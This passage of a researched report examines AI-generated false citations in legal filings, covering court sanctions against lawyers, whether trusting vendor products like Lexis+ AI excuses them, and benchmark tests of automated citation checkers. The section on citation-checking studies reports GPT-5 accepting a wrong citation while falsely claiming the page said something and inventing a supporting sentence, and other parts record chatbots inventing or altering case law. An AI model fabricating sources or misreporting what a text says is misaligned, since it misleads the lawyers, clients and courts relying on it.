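In the last row, lawyers are assumed to name a legal product in 60% of the cases where they used one, but ChatGPT in only 15%. The 57 ChatGPT entries would then represent 380 cases, and the 35 entries for legal products about 58. Such a gap in naming rates is plausible because relying on a paid legal product is a better excuse, but nobody has measured it. Even this row assumes that courts catch errors from both kinds of tool equally often, which may be wrong because an invented case is easier to catch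 than a misdescribed one.

In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, the vendor Clio divides about 40 million American cases filed since January 2023 by the 955 or so that Charlotin had listed, and gets one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. Clio acknowledges that the count leaves out errors nobody caught. The bigger problem is that the 40 million include every case in which nobody used AI. If people had used AI to write legal arguments in 1% of the 40 million, the rate would be about one per 420 of the cases that used it.

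Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a November 2026 study that found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California, compared with almost none in 2022. The estimate depends heavily on the method, as one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints under different settings. The researchers therefore calibrated their own method with filings from Charlotin's database.

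*Pro Se Automation*, a study of federal courts, found that people without lawyers filed 16.8% of non-prisoner civil cases in fiscal year 2025, up from a long-run level of about 11%. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* reports the study's estimate that one in five complaints contains AI-generated text. These figures allow a guess at the first item in the formula for AI as a whole, but they aren't broken down by tool, so they can't help compare Westlaw or Lexis with ChatGPT.

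### Are subtler errors replacing invented cases?

Several observers think false quotations and misrepresented authority are replacing invented cases. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites the Fifth Circuit's remark to that effect in *Fletcher*. A November report in *Texas Lawyer*, linked in Robert's article, raised the same possibility when the number of fake citations fell.

The database entries do not show such a shift, at least up to January 2026. Burton found invented cases or citations in 91% of 342 American entries through October 2025, more than half of them alongside other errors. Of the 50 entries from January 2026, 44 are American, and 41 of those (93%) list fabricated material. Across all 50, 17 list misrepresented material and ten list false quotations, but only three list no fabrication. The January entries cover only two weeks, and the mix may have changed later in the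 year.

The way decisions enter the database could also hide a shift from inventing cases to misrepresenting real ones. Judges readily suspect AI when they can't find a cited case anywhere. But when a brief exaggerates what a real case decided, the judge may blame ordinary bad lawyering and never mention AI, which keeps the decision out of the database. Such a shift would therefore appear partly as a fall in the total. The 2026 figures show a fall, but improved AI tools would produce much the same result.

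Errors can also change category during a dispute. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the plaintiffs' lawyer responded to a complaint about fabricated quotations by deleting the quotation marks and leaving the inaccurate descriptions in place. This turned false quotations into misrepresented authority but did not make the brief more accurate.

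If invented cases really are becoming rarer, wider use of closed-corpus tools could be one reason, since looking up a citation in a database exposes most invented cases. General chatbots may also have improved, and more lawyers may be checking that their cases exist. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that anyone can now check this with a free lookup tool, which won't show whether the case supports the argument. Lawyers who check only that cases exist would remove the invented ones from their briefs but still file the misrepresented ones, whichever software they had used.

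A better test would track the types of error over time in cases where a court established that the lawyer used a closed-corpus tool. The 30 to 40 entries that name a legal product are too few for this, and many rest only on the lawyer's word.

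## Sanctions, and whether trusting a legal research product is a defence

Courts rarely excuse a lawyer for trusting a legal research product. They punish the failure to check a citation, so it usually makes little difference whether the citation came from ChatGPT or Lexis. A judge could still impose a lighter penalty because of that trust, but the published cases show little sign of this. The lawyer's honesty after the error came to light has mattered much more.

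### What a lawyer certifies by signing

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that existing law supports its legal arguments, or that there is a serious argument for changing the law. The lawyer must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", which for a citation means at least opening the case. The law firm Steptoe notes that appeals courts enforce the same duty through their own rules.

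A lawyer can violate Rule 11 while acting honestly. In *Twist It Up, Inc. v. Annie International, Inc.* (2025), Chief Judge Dolly Gee of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California could not find two of the five cases cited in a brief. She quoted an earlier ruling that a violation "does not require subjective bad faith". Sincerely believing a vendor's marketing is therefore not enough, because the lawyer's inquiry must also have been reasonable.

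The duty covers false quotations and misrepresented authority as well as invented cases. In *Kaur v. Desso* (2025), a federal judge in New York saw "no reason to distinguish" invented cases from invented quotations attributed to real cases, according to Charlotin's database.

Judges also have an inherent power to punish abuse of the court process, usually for bad faith or something close to it. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court used this power to reprimand Rudy Renfer, a former federal prosecutor. Renfer had drafted a brief with generative AI and not checked its quotations or descriptions of rulings.

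State rules of professional conduct add duties of competence, candor to the court and supervision of colleagues and staff. In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), the court fined Lenden Webb for failing to supervise the lawyer who had used CoCounsel. State disciplinary authorities enforce these rules and can disbar a lawyer.

### Does a curated product need less checking?

The best support for checking a legal product less is the American Bar Association (ABA)'s Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer should check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts may not need to read every contract if they have already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller batch and found them accurate. According to the opinion, a tool designed for legal practice "may require less independent verification or review",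 particularly if the lawyer has good experience with it.

A lawyer could easily misread the lighter standard as permission to trust Westlaw or Lexis. It may suit brainstorming or a first pass through documents, but it does not extend to the authorities in a brief. In its discussion of duties to courts, the ABA tells lawyers to review AI output, including citations, before filing it and to correct any misstatements of law. The opinion is only advisory.

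Checking a sample of a tool's citations is a poor way to detect rare errors. Suppose a tool gets 2% of its citations wrong. A lawyer who checks 50 of them has about a 36% chance of finding no errors, yet about a third of briefs with 20 citations from that tool would contain at least one wrong citation.

Courts have been stricter than the ABA's wording might suggest. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, wrote in *Lnu v. Blanche*, a precedential order from June 2026, that it is not enough to check that citations are real and roughly on topic, and that a competent lawyer "must also read and reason". Bobb (2026), in *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions*, concludes from two other appeals court rulings that lawyers have the same duties even when they use a language model built for law.

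### From a $5,000 fine to suspension

Penalties have become much heavier since *Mata*, although small fines remain common.

| Case | Main penalty | What counted against the lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (June 2023) | $5,000, shared by two lawyers and their firm | They stood by the invented cases |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025) | Public reprimand, removal from the case and referral to the bar | The judge thought that fines had not deterred others |
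| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (December 2025 and March 2026) | $110,204, mostly the other side's legal fees | The amount of invented material |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens* (March 2026) | $15,000 each, plus the other side's legal fees and double costs | They refused to explain the citations and had been disciplined before |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026) | Six-month suspension from practice before the Ninth Circuit | They called the errors typos |
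| Arleesha Wilson, Ohio (November 2026) | Indefinite suspension | She concealed the invented cases and neglected other clients |

In *Mata*, when questioned about the cases they had cited, the lawyers filed what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel found "acts of conscious avoidance", as Charlotin records, and sanctioned them for standing by the fake cases as well as for the original error. The cover-up mattered legally because federal courts in New York generally require bad faith when a judge, rather than the other side, raises Rule 11 sanctions.

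The *Couvrette* total is less unusual than it looks because most of it, $94,704 according to Vaquill, was for the defendants' legal fees. The lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, owed $80,499 of that, and the local lawyer, Timothy Murphy, owed the rest because he had failed to take a meaningful part in the case. The remaining $15,500, from the earlier order, is about the same as one lawyer's fine in *Whiting*.

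*Whiting* began as a dispute over a 2022 fireworks show in Tennessee. The Sixth Circuit, which later decided *Farris*, found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact in the briefs. The judges ordered the two lawyers to say who had written the briefs and whether they had used AI. The lawyers replied that the order was void because no judge had signed it. LawNext reports that the court never decided whether AI was involved. It didn't need to, because a lawyer must read every cited case regardless of who or what found it. The judges set the fine at $15,000 partly because "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate".

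In *Lnu*, two immigration lawyers had filed nonexistent cases and false quotations. According to Steptoe, the judges saw "no upside" in denying AI use or passing off a hallucination as a typing error. Five days later, a federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* because both sides had filed AI-generated fakes.

Arleesha Wilson concealed her use of AI for longer. The city of Cleveland told a federal court that four cases in her brief did not exist, and the judge asked for copies. Wilson filed 1,395 pages of case law that did not include any of the four. At a contempt hearing, she offered three other cases from different courts or years, or with slightly different names, before admitting that she had used AI. The court fined her $7,500. She agreed to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026, according to Court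 News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

But Wilson's suspension is a poor guide to the usual penalty for citing four invented cases, because the disciplinary complaint covered five client matters. In one of them, a couple won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her over a roofing dispute. A lawyer with an otherwise clean record might well have received a much lighter penalty for the invented cases alone.

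Lawyers who admit their errors quickly tend to receive lighter sanctions. In *Dec v. Mullin*, a 2026 immigration case, the Seventh Circuit only admonished the lawyer. Bobb attributes this to the small number of errors, their lack of effect on the outcome, and the lawyer's genuine acceptance of responsibility. A Hawaii appeals court fined another lawyer $100 for one nonexistent case, citing his candor and the steps he had taken to fix the problem.

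Candor doesn't guarantee leniency, though. The lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* apologized profusely, but the judge still removed them from the case. She also refused to treat embarrassing press coverage as a reason for leniency, whereas the judge in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* limited Renfer's punishment because of the damage already done to his career.

### Blaming the product

*Flowz Digital v. Caroline Dalal*, a 2025 case in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, tested the reliance defense most directly. The court issued an order to show cause after Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. could not find *Shell Petroleum N.V. v. Republic of Costa Rica*, one of the cases cited by Flowz's lawyer, Omid Khalifeh. Two other cited cases were real but seemed to have little to do with the argument. Khalifeh had also ignored the judge's standing order, which required lawyers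 to disclose any use of generative AI in drafting a filing.

Khalifeh's response named Lexis+ AI and quoted LexisNexis's promise of hallucination-free citations. According to Charlotin's LLRX article, it described the reliance on the tool as "grounded in the platform's reputation and its explicit assurance of citation accuracy". On May 30, 2025, the court fined Khalifeh $3,500 and ordered a report to the bar. Less than a month later, Chief Judge Gee cited the sanction in *Twist It Up*. She described Khalifeh as a lawyer who had admitted using AI but did not mention Lexis.

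Subscribing to Lexis weakened the defense, because a subscriber can look up a case in seconds and so has less excuse for failing to check it. LexisNexis had also promised only that *linked* citations were free of hallucination. The passage of Khalifeh's response quoted in Charlotin's database leaves out the word "linked", and the entry does not report whether *Shell Petroleum* had a link. If it had none, LexisNexis had technically kept its promise. As evidence about the product, *Flowz* is, like *Hill*, an admission that names one tool.

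The lawyer who used Eve gave a more sympathetic account. The lawyer had hesitated to use AI because of stories about invented cases, but said that Eve's presentations and training sessions were reassuring about safeguards. Charlotin's article does not name the case or report the outcome, so it doesn't show whether this explanation helped. Eve's *Overview* help page says that the product takes case law from a purpose-built database "rather than model recall", and also explains how users should verify the answers.

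Blaming a checking tool has not worked as a defence either. Glenn Ellis, whose nine citations in a Washington case were all wrong, said that Lexis+ AI had failed to catch the errors. Judge Amit Mehta still found that Ellis had acted recklessly and ordered him to pay the other side's legal fees for dealing with the brief (National Law Review, *More Sanctions + Inquiries Against Lawyers + Judges for Cite Hallucinations*, 2025).

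An Israeli court was harsher in *Mahala v. Clalit* (2025). A lawyer blamed Takdin AI, an AI-enabled legal database, for at least eight citations that were fictitious or irrelevant. One was to a real decision that was clearly marked as overturned by a higher court. The court struck out the class action, ruled the lawyer unfit to represent the class, and imposed penalties totaling 50,000 shekels.

At least one case appears to be an exception. In *Gharavi v. Google*, the judge excused a lawyer who had relied on Bloomberg Law. AI may have had no part in that error, and an ordinary database error might deserve more sympathy, but the case shows that relying on a research service can sometimes fully excuse a lawyer.

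Reliance could also be mitigation, meaning that the lawyer broke the rule but deserves a lighter penalty. One way to look for this is to compare *Flowz* with sanctions from the same few months against lawyers who used general chatbots. The details come from Charlotin's database.

| Case (2025) | Tool | Errors listed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Flowz* | Lexis+ AI | 1 invented case, 2 misrepresented | $3,500 and a report to the bar |
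| *Garner v. Kadince* | ChatGPT | 1 invented case | $1,000 donation, the other side's legal fees and a refund to the client |
| *Kaur v. Desso* | Claude | 4 false quotations | $1,000 and a course |
| *In re Martin* | ChatGPT | 1 invented case, 3 false quotations | $5,500 and a course |

These four cases show no sign that courts sanction lawyers more lightly for using Lexis. They can't rule it out, though, because the lawyers also differed in how candid they were and how many rules they broke. Khalifeh, for example, had violated the disclosure order as well as Rule 11.

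Blaming a product can also backfire if the lawyer gets the facts wrong. A Texas lawyer named Chang first blamed a Westlaw research tool for errors, then realized they came from pasting the draft into ChatGPT to improve the writing. ChatGPT had changed some of the real Westlaw citations and added others, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Attorney Sanctioned Over AI-Generated Citations in Filing*. In Connecticut, a lawyer named Stich blamed three nonexistent cases on the legal research tool Descrybe. Law360's *Judge Warns Fake AI Cites May Need 'Eye-Catching Sanction'* reports that the vendor disputes that its platform can draft documents.

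### Can anyone make the vendor pay?

No lawyer or client appears to have brought a public claim against LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters over an invented citation. Nippon Life has sued OpenAI, and the State Bar of California's *Panel 2 Written Materials* list a 2026 essay in which Eran Kahana argues that *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* is a product liability case. The plaintiff is an insurance company and the defendant makes a general chatbot, so the case may have little relevance to a lawyer's claim against a research vendor.

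Such a lawyer would probably argue that the vendor had misrepresented the product or broken a promise about it. The contract would be the first obstacle. Subscription terms for legal databases typically disclaim any guarantee of accuracy and cap the vendor's liability, often at roughly what the customer has paid. They also tend to exclude promises not in the written agreement, which would be a problem for Webb because his reassurance about CoCounsel came from a salesperson.

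The lawyer would then have to show that relying on the promise was reasonable, even though a court had probably just sanctioned them for not making a reasonable inquiry. The vendor could also point to its own advice to check everything. LexisNexis now tells customers in *The Next Era of Legal AI Will Be Defined by Trust* that professional rules and case law "increasingly require lawyers to verify AI-generated work". The strongest claim would involve a specific written promise and proof that the product did not meet it, such as a linked citation to a case that did not exist.

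A client, by contrast, has usually signed no contract with the vendor. A client who lost because of a false citation would most obviously sue the lawyer for malpractice.

### Verification rules and the English courts

Some courts have added explicit rules on checking citations. Florida amended its court rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", as quoted by UNC Law Library. "Exist" plainly covers invented cases. "Accurately cited" should cover wrong page numbers and perhaps false quotations, but a lawyer could argue that it does not cover a correctly cited case that fails to support the point. Rule 11 and its state equivalents would still apply to that error.

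Judge Blumenfeld's standing order in *Flowz* was broader in one respect, because it required lawyers to certify that all AI-generated content was accurate. But it applied only to lawyers who used generative AI, and some may not realize that a feature inside Westlaw or Microsoft Word counts. A rule that covers every citation avoids this problem.

Some lawyers think generative AI has also removed an older safeguard. In *Judges' AI orders keep trickling in as fake citations persist*, Jacob Canter of the law firm Crowell & Moring points out that a traditional search returned no results when there were no relevant cases, whereas a generative tool may make up a case.

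The leading English ruling is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which the High Court considered two incidents together. In one, a barrister cited five nonexistent cases in a housing dispute. In the other, 18 of the 45 cases cited in a claim against Qatar National Bank did not exist. The client had done the research with AI, and the solicitor relied on it without checking.

The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, which include the databases of reputable legal publishers. A lawyer can therefore check an AI answer by opening the case itself in Westlaw or Lexis. Nothing in the ruling suggests that an answer written by AI from the same database would count as an authoritative source.

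The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It did not accept the barrister's denial of AI use, and it found grounds for contempt proceedings against the barrister but chose not to start them. It warned that penalties could range from public criticism to a referral to the police.

The Law Gazette reports that an English judge admonished a large firm, Pinsent Masons, over inaccurate evidence from an AI tool that the firm was piloting. When the judge questioned a citation, the junior associate responsible replied with an AI-generated explanation that was also inaccurate.

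### Have sanctions deterred anyone?

Many judges think modest fines have failed. The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* wrote that there "would not be so many cases to cite" if fines and public embarrassment worked, as quoted in Daily Journal's *Alabama case shows how AI shortcuts can be a fast track*. The annual number of American fabricated-citation cases involving lawyers has risen steeply since *Mata*.

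This growth shows that sanctions have not stopped the problem, but without them the total might have been much higher. Far more lawyers now use AI, and no database records the ones who started checking their citations after reading about *Mata*. The apparent fall in new cases during 2026 doesn't prove that sanctions work either, since it could have other causes.

Repeat offenders provide more direct evidence about individual lawyers:

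- In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered Steven Feldman to explain the false citations in a brief. His response contained another, a made-up quotation from *Mata* itself. Feldman kept filing false citations after further warnings, and the judge entered a default judgment against the client. She thought the threat of sanctions had clearly not deterred him, according to the National Law Review.
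- A New Jersey lawyer named Rajan received a $5,000 fine for a second offense. The judge threatened a disciplinary referral if there was a third, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI*.
- In *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, a Florida lawyer continued to file hallucinated material after a warning and eventually owed $85,567 in the defendants' legal fees.

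Few sanctioned lawyers have appeared in a second published case, and those who have may be unusually careless. Some repeat errors will have gone unnoticed.

Deterrence depends on how likely lawyers think they are to be caught, as well as on the size of the penalty. Suppose that checking a brief takes three hours that the lawyer could otherwise bill at $300 an hour, for a total of $900. If money were the only consideration, a $5,000 fine would make checking worthwhile only if the chance of a sanction was above 18%. With the $110,204 in *Couvrette*, the threshold is below 1%. The threat of suspension should lower it further for anyone who wants to keep practicing.

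Nobody knows the real chance of getting caught, but opposing lawyers do miss errors. In a dispute involving IBSpot.com, the other side objected to one quotation, but a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania had already noticed several false citations or quotations. Some fines also remain small. The June 2026 Digital Journal report describes a judge who said ignorance of AI's risks was "no longer an excuse", then imposed a $1,000 fine and a three-hour course.

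*Reasonable or Overreach?*, published by the legal technology organization EDRM, argues that the sanctions in *Johnson v. Dunn* may have gone too far, and that calibrated penalties can deter lawyers while protecting their clients. Penalties for lawyers can hurt their clients. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer, and Feldman's client lost by default.

Larger fines will also do little to deter a lawyer who believes that a product can't invent cases, since that lawyer sees no risk. Webb and the Eve customer both said a vendor had reassured them. For lawyers like these, accurate sales presentations and training might prevent more errors than another increase in fines.

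## Whether automatic checks can make grounding a guarantee

A vendor could prevent many of the errors that lead to sanctions by checking each answer before the lawyer sees it. Whether those checks would justify a guarantee depends on what the vendor guarantees. With a complete database, software can confirm almost perfectly that a case exists, but it is much less reliable at confirming that the case supports the lawyer's point.

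### What a vendor could promise

In this table, ordinary software means a program that looks things up and compares text by fixed rules, without a language model.

| Property | What the check needs | Can ordinary software do it? |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists | A complete index of decisions | Yes |
| The name matches the citation | The same index, with rules for abbreviations | Yes, with some false alarms |
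| The quotation is exact | The full text of the opinion | Mostly |
| The page reference is right | Text with the publisher's page numbers | Yes for a quotation, no for a paraphrase |
| The case is still good law | A citator | Only by looking up a judgment that the citator has already made |
| The case supports the point | A careful reading of the opinion | No |
| The answer omits nothing decisive | A search of all the relevant law | No |

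A vendor can promise that every citation marked as verified matches a decision in its database, but not that an unmatched citation is fake, because no database holds every ruling. If the software compares case names as well as citation numbers, it should also prevent an invented case's citation from linking to an unrelated case. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* notes that database lookups can catch both nonexistent cases and mismatched names, while checking quotations, page references and rulings requires the opinions themselves, which Westlaw and Lexis have.

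A citator's report on whether a case is still good law depends on judgments about what later courts meant. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes on Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Paul Hellyer, a law librarian, of 357 instances in which at least one of three citators had marked a later decision as negative toward an earlier one. All three agreed on only 53. Hellyer found that Shepard's missed or wrongly described the negative treatment in 33% of instances, KeyCite in 38% and Bloomberg's BCite in 72%. The sample left out every case on which no citator flagged a problem, so these rates don't measure how often a citator is wrong in ordinary use. Still, with errors like these, a vendor can't guarantee that a case is good law just by connecting its AI to its citator.

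The last property is the hardest to check, because examining the citations in an answer can't reveal one that should have been there.

### How a false quotation gets past the full text

A computer can easily compare a quotation with the text of an opinion. If a vendor with the full text still lets a false quotation through, one possible reason is that its product doesn't make the comparison. When LexisNexis announced Shepard's Verify in May 2026, it described the feature as confirming that "cited authority exists and is retrievable", according to LawNext's *LexisNexis Expands Lexis+ with Protégé* (2026). A made-up quotation attributed to a real case would pass that check. LexisNexis's later description also covers quotations and whether the authority supports the argument, so the company may have expanded the feature.

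Thomson Reuters has put more emphasis on what happens before the model writes. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Opens Early Access to the Next Generation of CoCounsel Legal* (2026) reports that under the company's standard, answers are grounded in authoritative content from the first step of reasoning "rather than checked ...". CoCounsel also has a "citation ledger", which, according to Thomson Reuters (2026), tracks every source the AI draws on and confirms that it read each one. The grounding standard controls what the model reads, and the ledger should help against invented cases, but the model can still misquote an opinion it has read. The company's newer Deep Research Verify does check the finished assertion against the source.

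Even a product that compares quotations needs a rule for how close a match must be. Lawyers legitimately shorten quotations with ellipses, change words in square brackets and leave out citations in the middle of a sentence. Requiring an exact match would reject many of these quotations, while a looser rule would let through small changes, which can matter. In one brief that the legal software company Filevine examined, a lawyer quoted a federal statute as starting a deadline at the "first" violation. The statute does not contain the word "first", which the lawyer used to argue that part of a claim was too late.

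A quotation can also pass a text search when the words appear in the opinion but the court never adopted them. Another brief said that a federal appeals court had held that "100% healed" policies, which require employees to recover fully before returning to work, are illegal. According to Legal Tech Monitor, the phrase was the plaintiff's, and the opinion used it only when recounting a request to return to work without restrictions.

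Finally, a draft may change after it is checked. The Texas lawyer who pasted a draft into ChatGPT to improve the writing ended up with altered versions of real Westlaw citations.

### The Princeton test of AI checkers

Fixed rules can't do all the checking, so researchers have tested whether language models can do the rest. Liu and colleagues at Princeton sorted the citation errors in real court filings into five types and planted similar errors in excerpts from briefs.

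Their dataset has 1,300 excerpts. A thousand come from 245 federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and the researchers planted errors in half of these. The other 300 are descriptions of court rulings that language models had written for an earlier study, and the researchers checked each one against Westlaw. Altogether, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations contain an error.

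The researchers gave five models tools for looking up citations in CourtListener (a free database of U.S. court opinions), searching the text of opinions and searching the web. Each model could take up to 30 steps per excerpt. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the newer Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives each system's recall, the share of errors it found, on 390 excerpts held back for testing.

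| Error type | How the researchers made it | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | Changed the citation to an impossible one | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | Swapped in the name or citation of another real case | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page reference | Changed the page within the same case | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
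| Misrepresentation | Changed the ruling, or used a false description written by AI | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. The harmonic mean of these two figures, called the F1 score, was 55.0%. Claude Code had the best F1 score, 68.8%, because 76.1% of its flags were correct, although it found only 62.8% of the errors. A lawyer might still prefer GPT-5, since dismissing a false alarm takes a few minutes and missing an invented case can cost thousands of dollars.

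GPT-5's perfect score on nonexistent citations doesn't establish that it would catch every invented case. The reported percentages imply that the test set had only about 31 nonexistent citations, and a system that misses 9% of invented cases would have about a 5% chance of catching all 31. The planted citations also named reporters that don't exist, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*. Invented cases in real filings often have more plausible citations.

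In other respects, the test probably understates what a large vendor could achieve with the same models. About 10% of the citations in the briefs the researchers collected were not in CourtListener. The test set included 132 of these, all correct, but GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of them and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%. About a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which partly explains the poor results on page references. Westlaw and Lexis have far fewer of these gaps, so their databases may prevent more fabrication when software uses them to check answers than when a model uses them to write answers.

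But a complete database wouldn't fix everything. GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of the test excerpts, even though the median excerpt contained only two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. GPT-5 did find more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, including a misspelling of the well-known Supreme Court case *Plyler v. Doe*.

### Checking whether a case supports the point

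A model needs the source text to check a citation properly. Without its search tools, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors in the Princeton test. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes a California lawyer in *Noland v. Land of the Free* who used ChatGPT to improve a brief. He then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok to look for errors. The court found that 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were invented and fined the lawyer $10,000. Steptoe argues that the same models are good at catching errors when they are given the sources and told to check everything against them.

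Automatic checks can't be relied on to guarantee grounding when a cited passage is on the right topic but doesn't support the point. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested 14 configurations of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs. The models received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, or the whole document if the citation gave no page. Verma left some citations unchanged and altered others in three ways.

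| Alteration | Share caught in court opinions | Share caught in briefs |
|---|---|---|
| A case from an unrelated document | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case cited in the same opinion | 74–93% | Not tested |
| A different page of the correct case | 37–61% | 52–83% |

The models also flagged 4–44% of the valid citations in the court opinions. The wrong-page results partly measure a minor mistake, since the correct case may support the point a few pages away. The second alteration is closer to misrepresented authority, because the case is real and on a related subject but doesn't support the proposition.

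GPT-5 sometimes gave false explanations for accepting a wrong citation. One citation quoted the words "statements must be analyzed in context" from an opinion about investors in a Trump casino. Verma changed the page reference to point to a passage about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation, claimed that the page "explicitly says" something similar, and supplied a sentence that is not on the page. About two-thirds of its wrong-page misses came with a claim of this kind. When it accepted a wrong page for a direct quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time, so a simple text search would have caught most of those errors.

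Demir and Canbaz got better results. They gave seven models the full text of 85 recent decisions by New York's highest court and 3,396 short claims about them. The models had to classify each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the decision. Gemini 3 Flash classified 97% of the claims correctly, and the other six models classified 81–95% correctly.

The two studies don't really conflict, because Demir and Canbaz accepted support anywhere in the decision, while Verma usually required it on a particular page. Gemini 3 Flash may also have had an advantage, because Demir and Canbaz used it to extract the example claims and apparently to write the test claims.

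On average, their models approved 15.4% of the claims that the decision didn't address, but only 4.3% of those it contradicted. The worst model, Llama 3.3, approved nearly half of the unaddressed claims. Some of these mistakes are arguable. In one, the decision cited a section of a traffic law by number, and the claim correctly described the offense as leaving the scene of an accident that caused injury. Demir and Canbaz counted approval as an error because the decision did not contain that description, but few judges would object to the description.

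They suggest combining several models, since only eight claims were misjudged by all seven. But a majority vote would have been wrong on 4.7% of the claims, slightly more often than the best model alone. Flagging a claim whenever any model flags it would miss fewer errors but produce more false alarms.

### Commercial citation checkers

Lawyers can already buy software that does some of this checking. In *Fighting Hallucinations*, Black describes seven products that either stand alone or work inside a drafting program, and calls such tools a "necessary insurance policy". Black tells lawyers they may need to understand a product's accuracy, but gives no accuracy figures for any of the seven.

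One of them is LawDroid's CiteCheck AI, which looks up citations in CourtListener. A journalist tested it for LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025), and it identified all the invented cases in the *Mata* filing in about 50 seconds. It also caught a couple of fake citations that the journalist had added to a genuine brief.

It also rejected several real cases. Some had only a Westlaw number, which CourtListener could not match. Others failed because the software required names to be at least 80% similar. In one case name, it scored the match between "U.S. Dep't of Justice" and "United States Department of Justice" at 71.7%. The journalist was happy to accept these false alarms to catch the fakes. That is reasonable for a short brief, but the tool gives the same message for a real unpublished case as for an invented one, so the lawyer still has to look up each rejected case.

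Filevine has published more detailed results for a checker in its LOIS platform. The company started with 1,314 matters in which a judge had identified suspect citations, then narrowed them to 68 federal matters with accessible records and filings by lawyers. Filevine's *Solving Hallucinations with LOIS* reports that the tool checked 2,073 citations, verified 61.8% and flagged 38.2% for a lawyer to review. The tool rated 8.4% as severe, mostly because the brief misdescribed the ruling or cited a wrong or nonexistent case.

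Legal Tech Monitor adds that the tool caught the defects the courts had already identified. This suggests good recall on errors a judge had noticed, but the published results don't show how many of the roughly 790 flags were correct. Some flags only meant that the software couldn't open the source. Filevine also didn't test any clean briefs, so its results give no false alarm rate for careful work. Its collection did not yet include statutes or regulations.

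LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025) describes a different kind of assurance, a Clearbrief report that gives a firm's partners an audit trail showing that someone or something has checked every citation. This would help a partner supervise other people's work, but its value depends on how accurate the checks are. Neither Clearbrief nor either of the two big publishers appears to have published independent error rates for its checker.

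### From one citation to a whole brief

Even a low error rate per citation can leave many briefs with at least one error. If a fraction *p* of citations are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among 20 citations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^20. The first two rates below come from Liu and colleagues' test of eight ChatGPT models, and are the highest they highlighted for a recent model and the lowest they highlighted for any model. These two rates cover invented cases and mismatched names, and are not rates for closed-corpus tools.

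| Share of citations that are wrong | Chance of at least one in a 20-citation brief | Error-free trials needed to support a rate this low |
|---|---|---|
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 74% | About 45 |
| 1.23% (GPT-4o, mid-2024) | 22% | About 240 |
| 0.1% | 2% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | About 30,000 |

Errors probably cluster in practice, because a question with little relevant law may lead a model to invent several cases at once. Fewer briefs would then contain errors, but those briefs would contain more of them.

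The last column uses the usual 95% confidence level. If a tester sees no errors in *n* trials, the highest plausible error rate is about 3/*n*. A perfect score on 200 citations is therefore compatible with a true error rate of 1.5%. At that rate, about a quarter of briefs with 20 citations would contain an error. Even at one error in 1,000 citations, a firm that files 500 such briefs a year would file about ten with a bad citation.

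Testing 3,000 citations is feasible. Liu and colleagues checked more than 8,000, and *LegalCiteBench* (2026) contains 23,646 test items, including some that require a model to spot incorrect citations. But a vendor that relied on testing alone would have to retest whenever it changed the model.

For invented cases, a vendor can do better by having ordinary software block every citation that doesn't match the database, whatever the model writes. The guarantee would then depend on the matching rules and the database, which change less often than the model and are easier to inspect. If the model invents 6.57% of its citations and the software blocks 99% of these, the chance that a 20-citation brief contains an invented case falls from 74% to about 1.3%.

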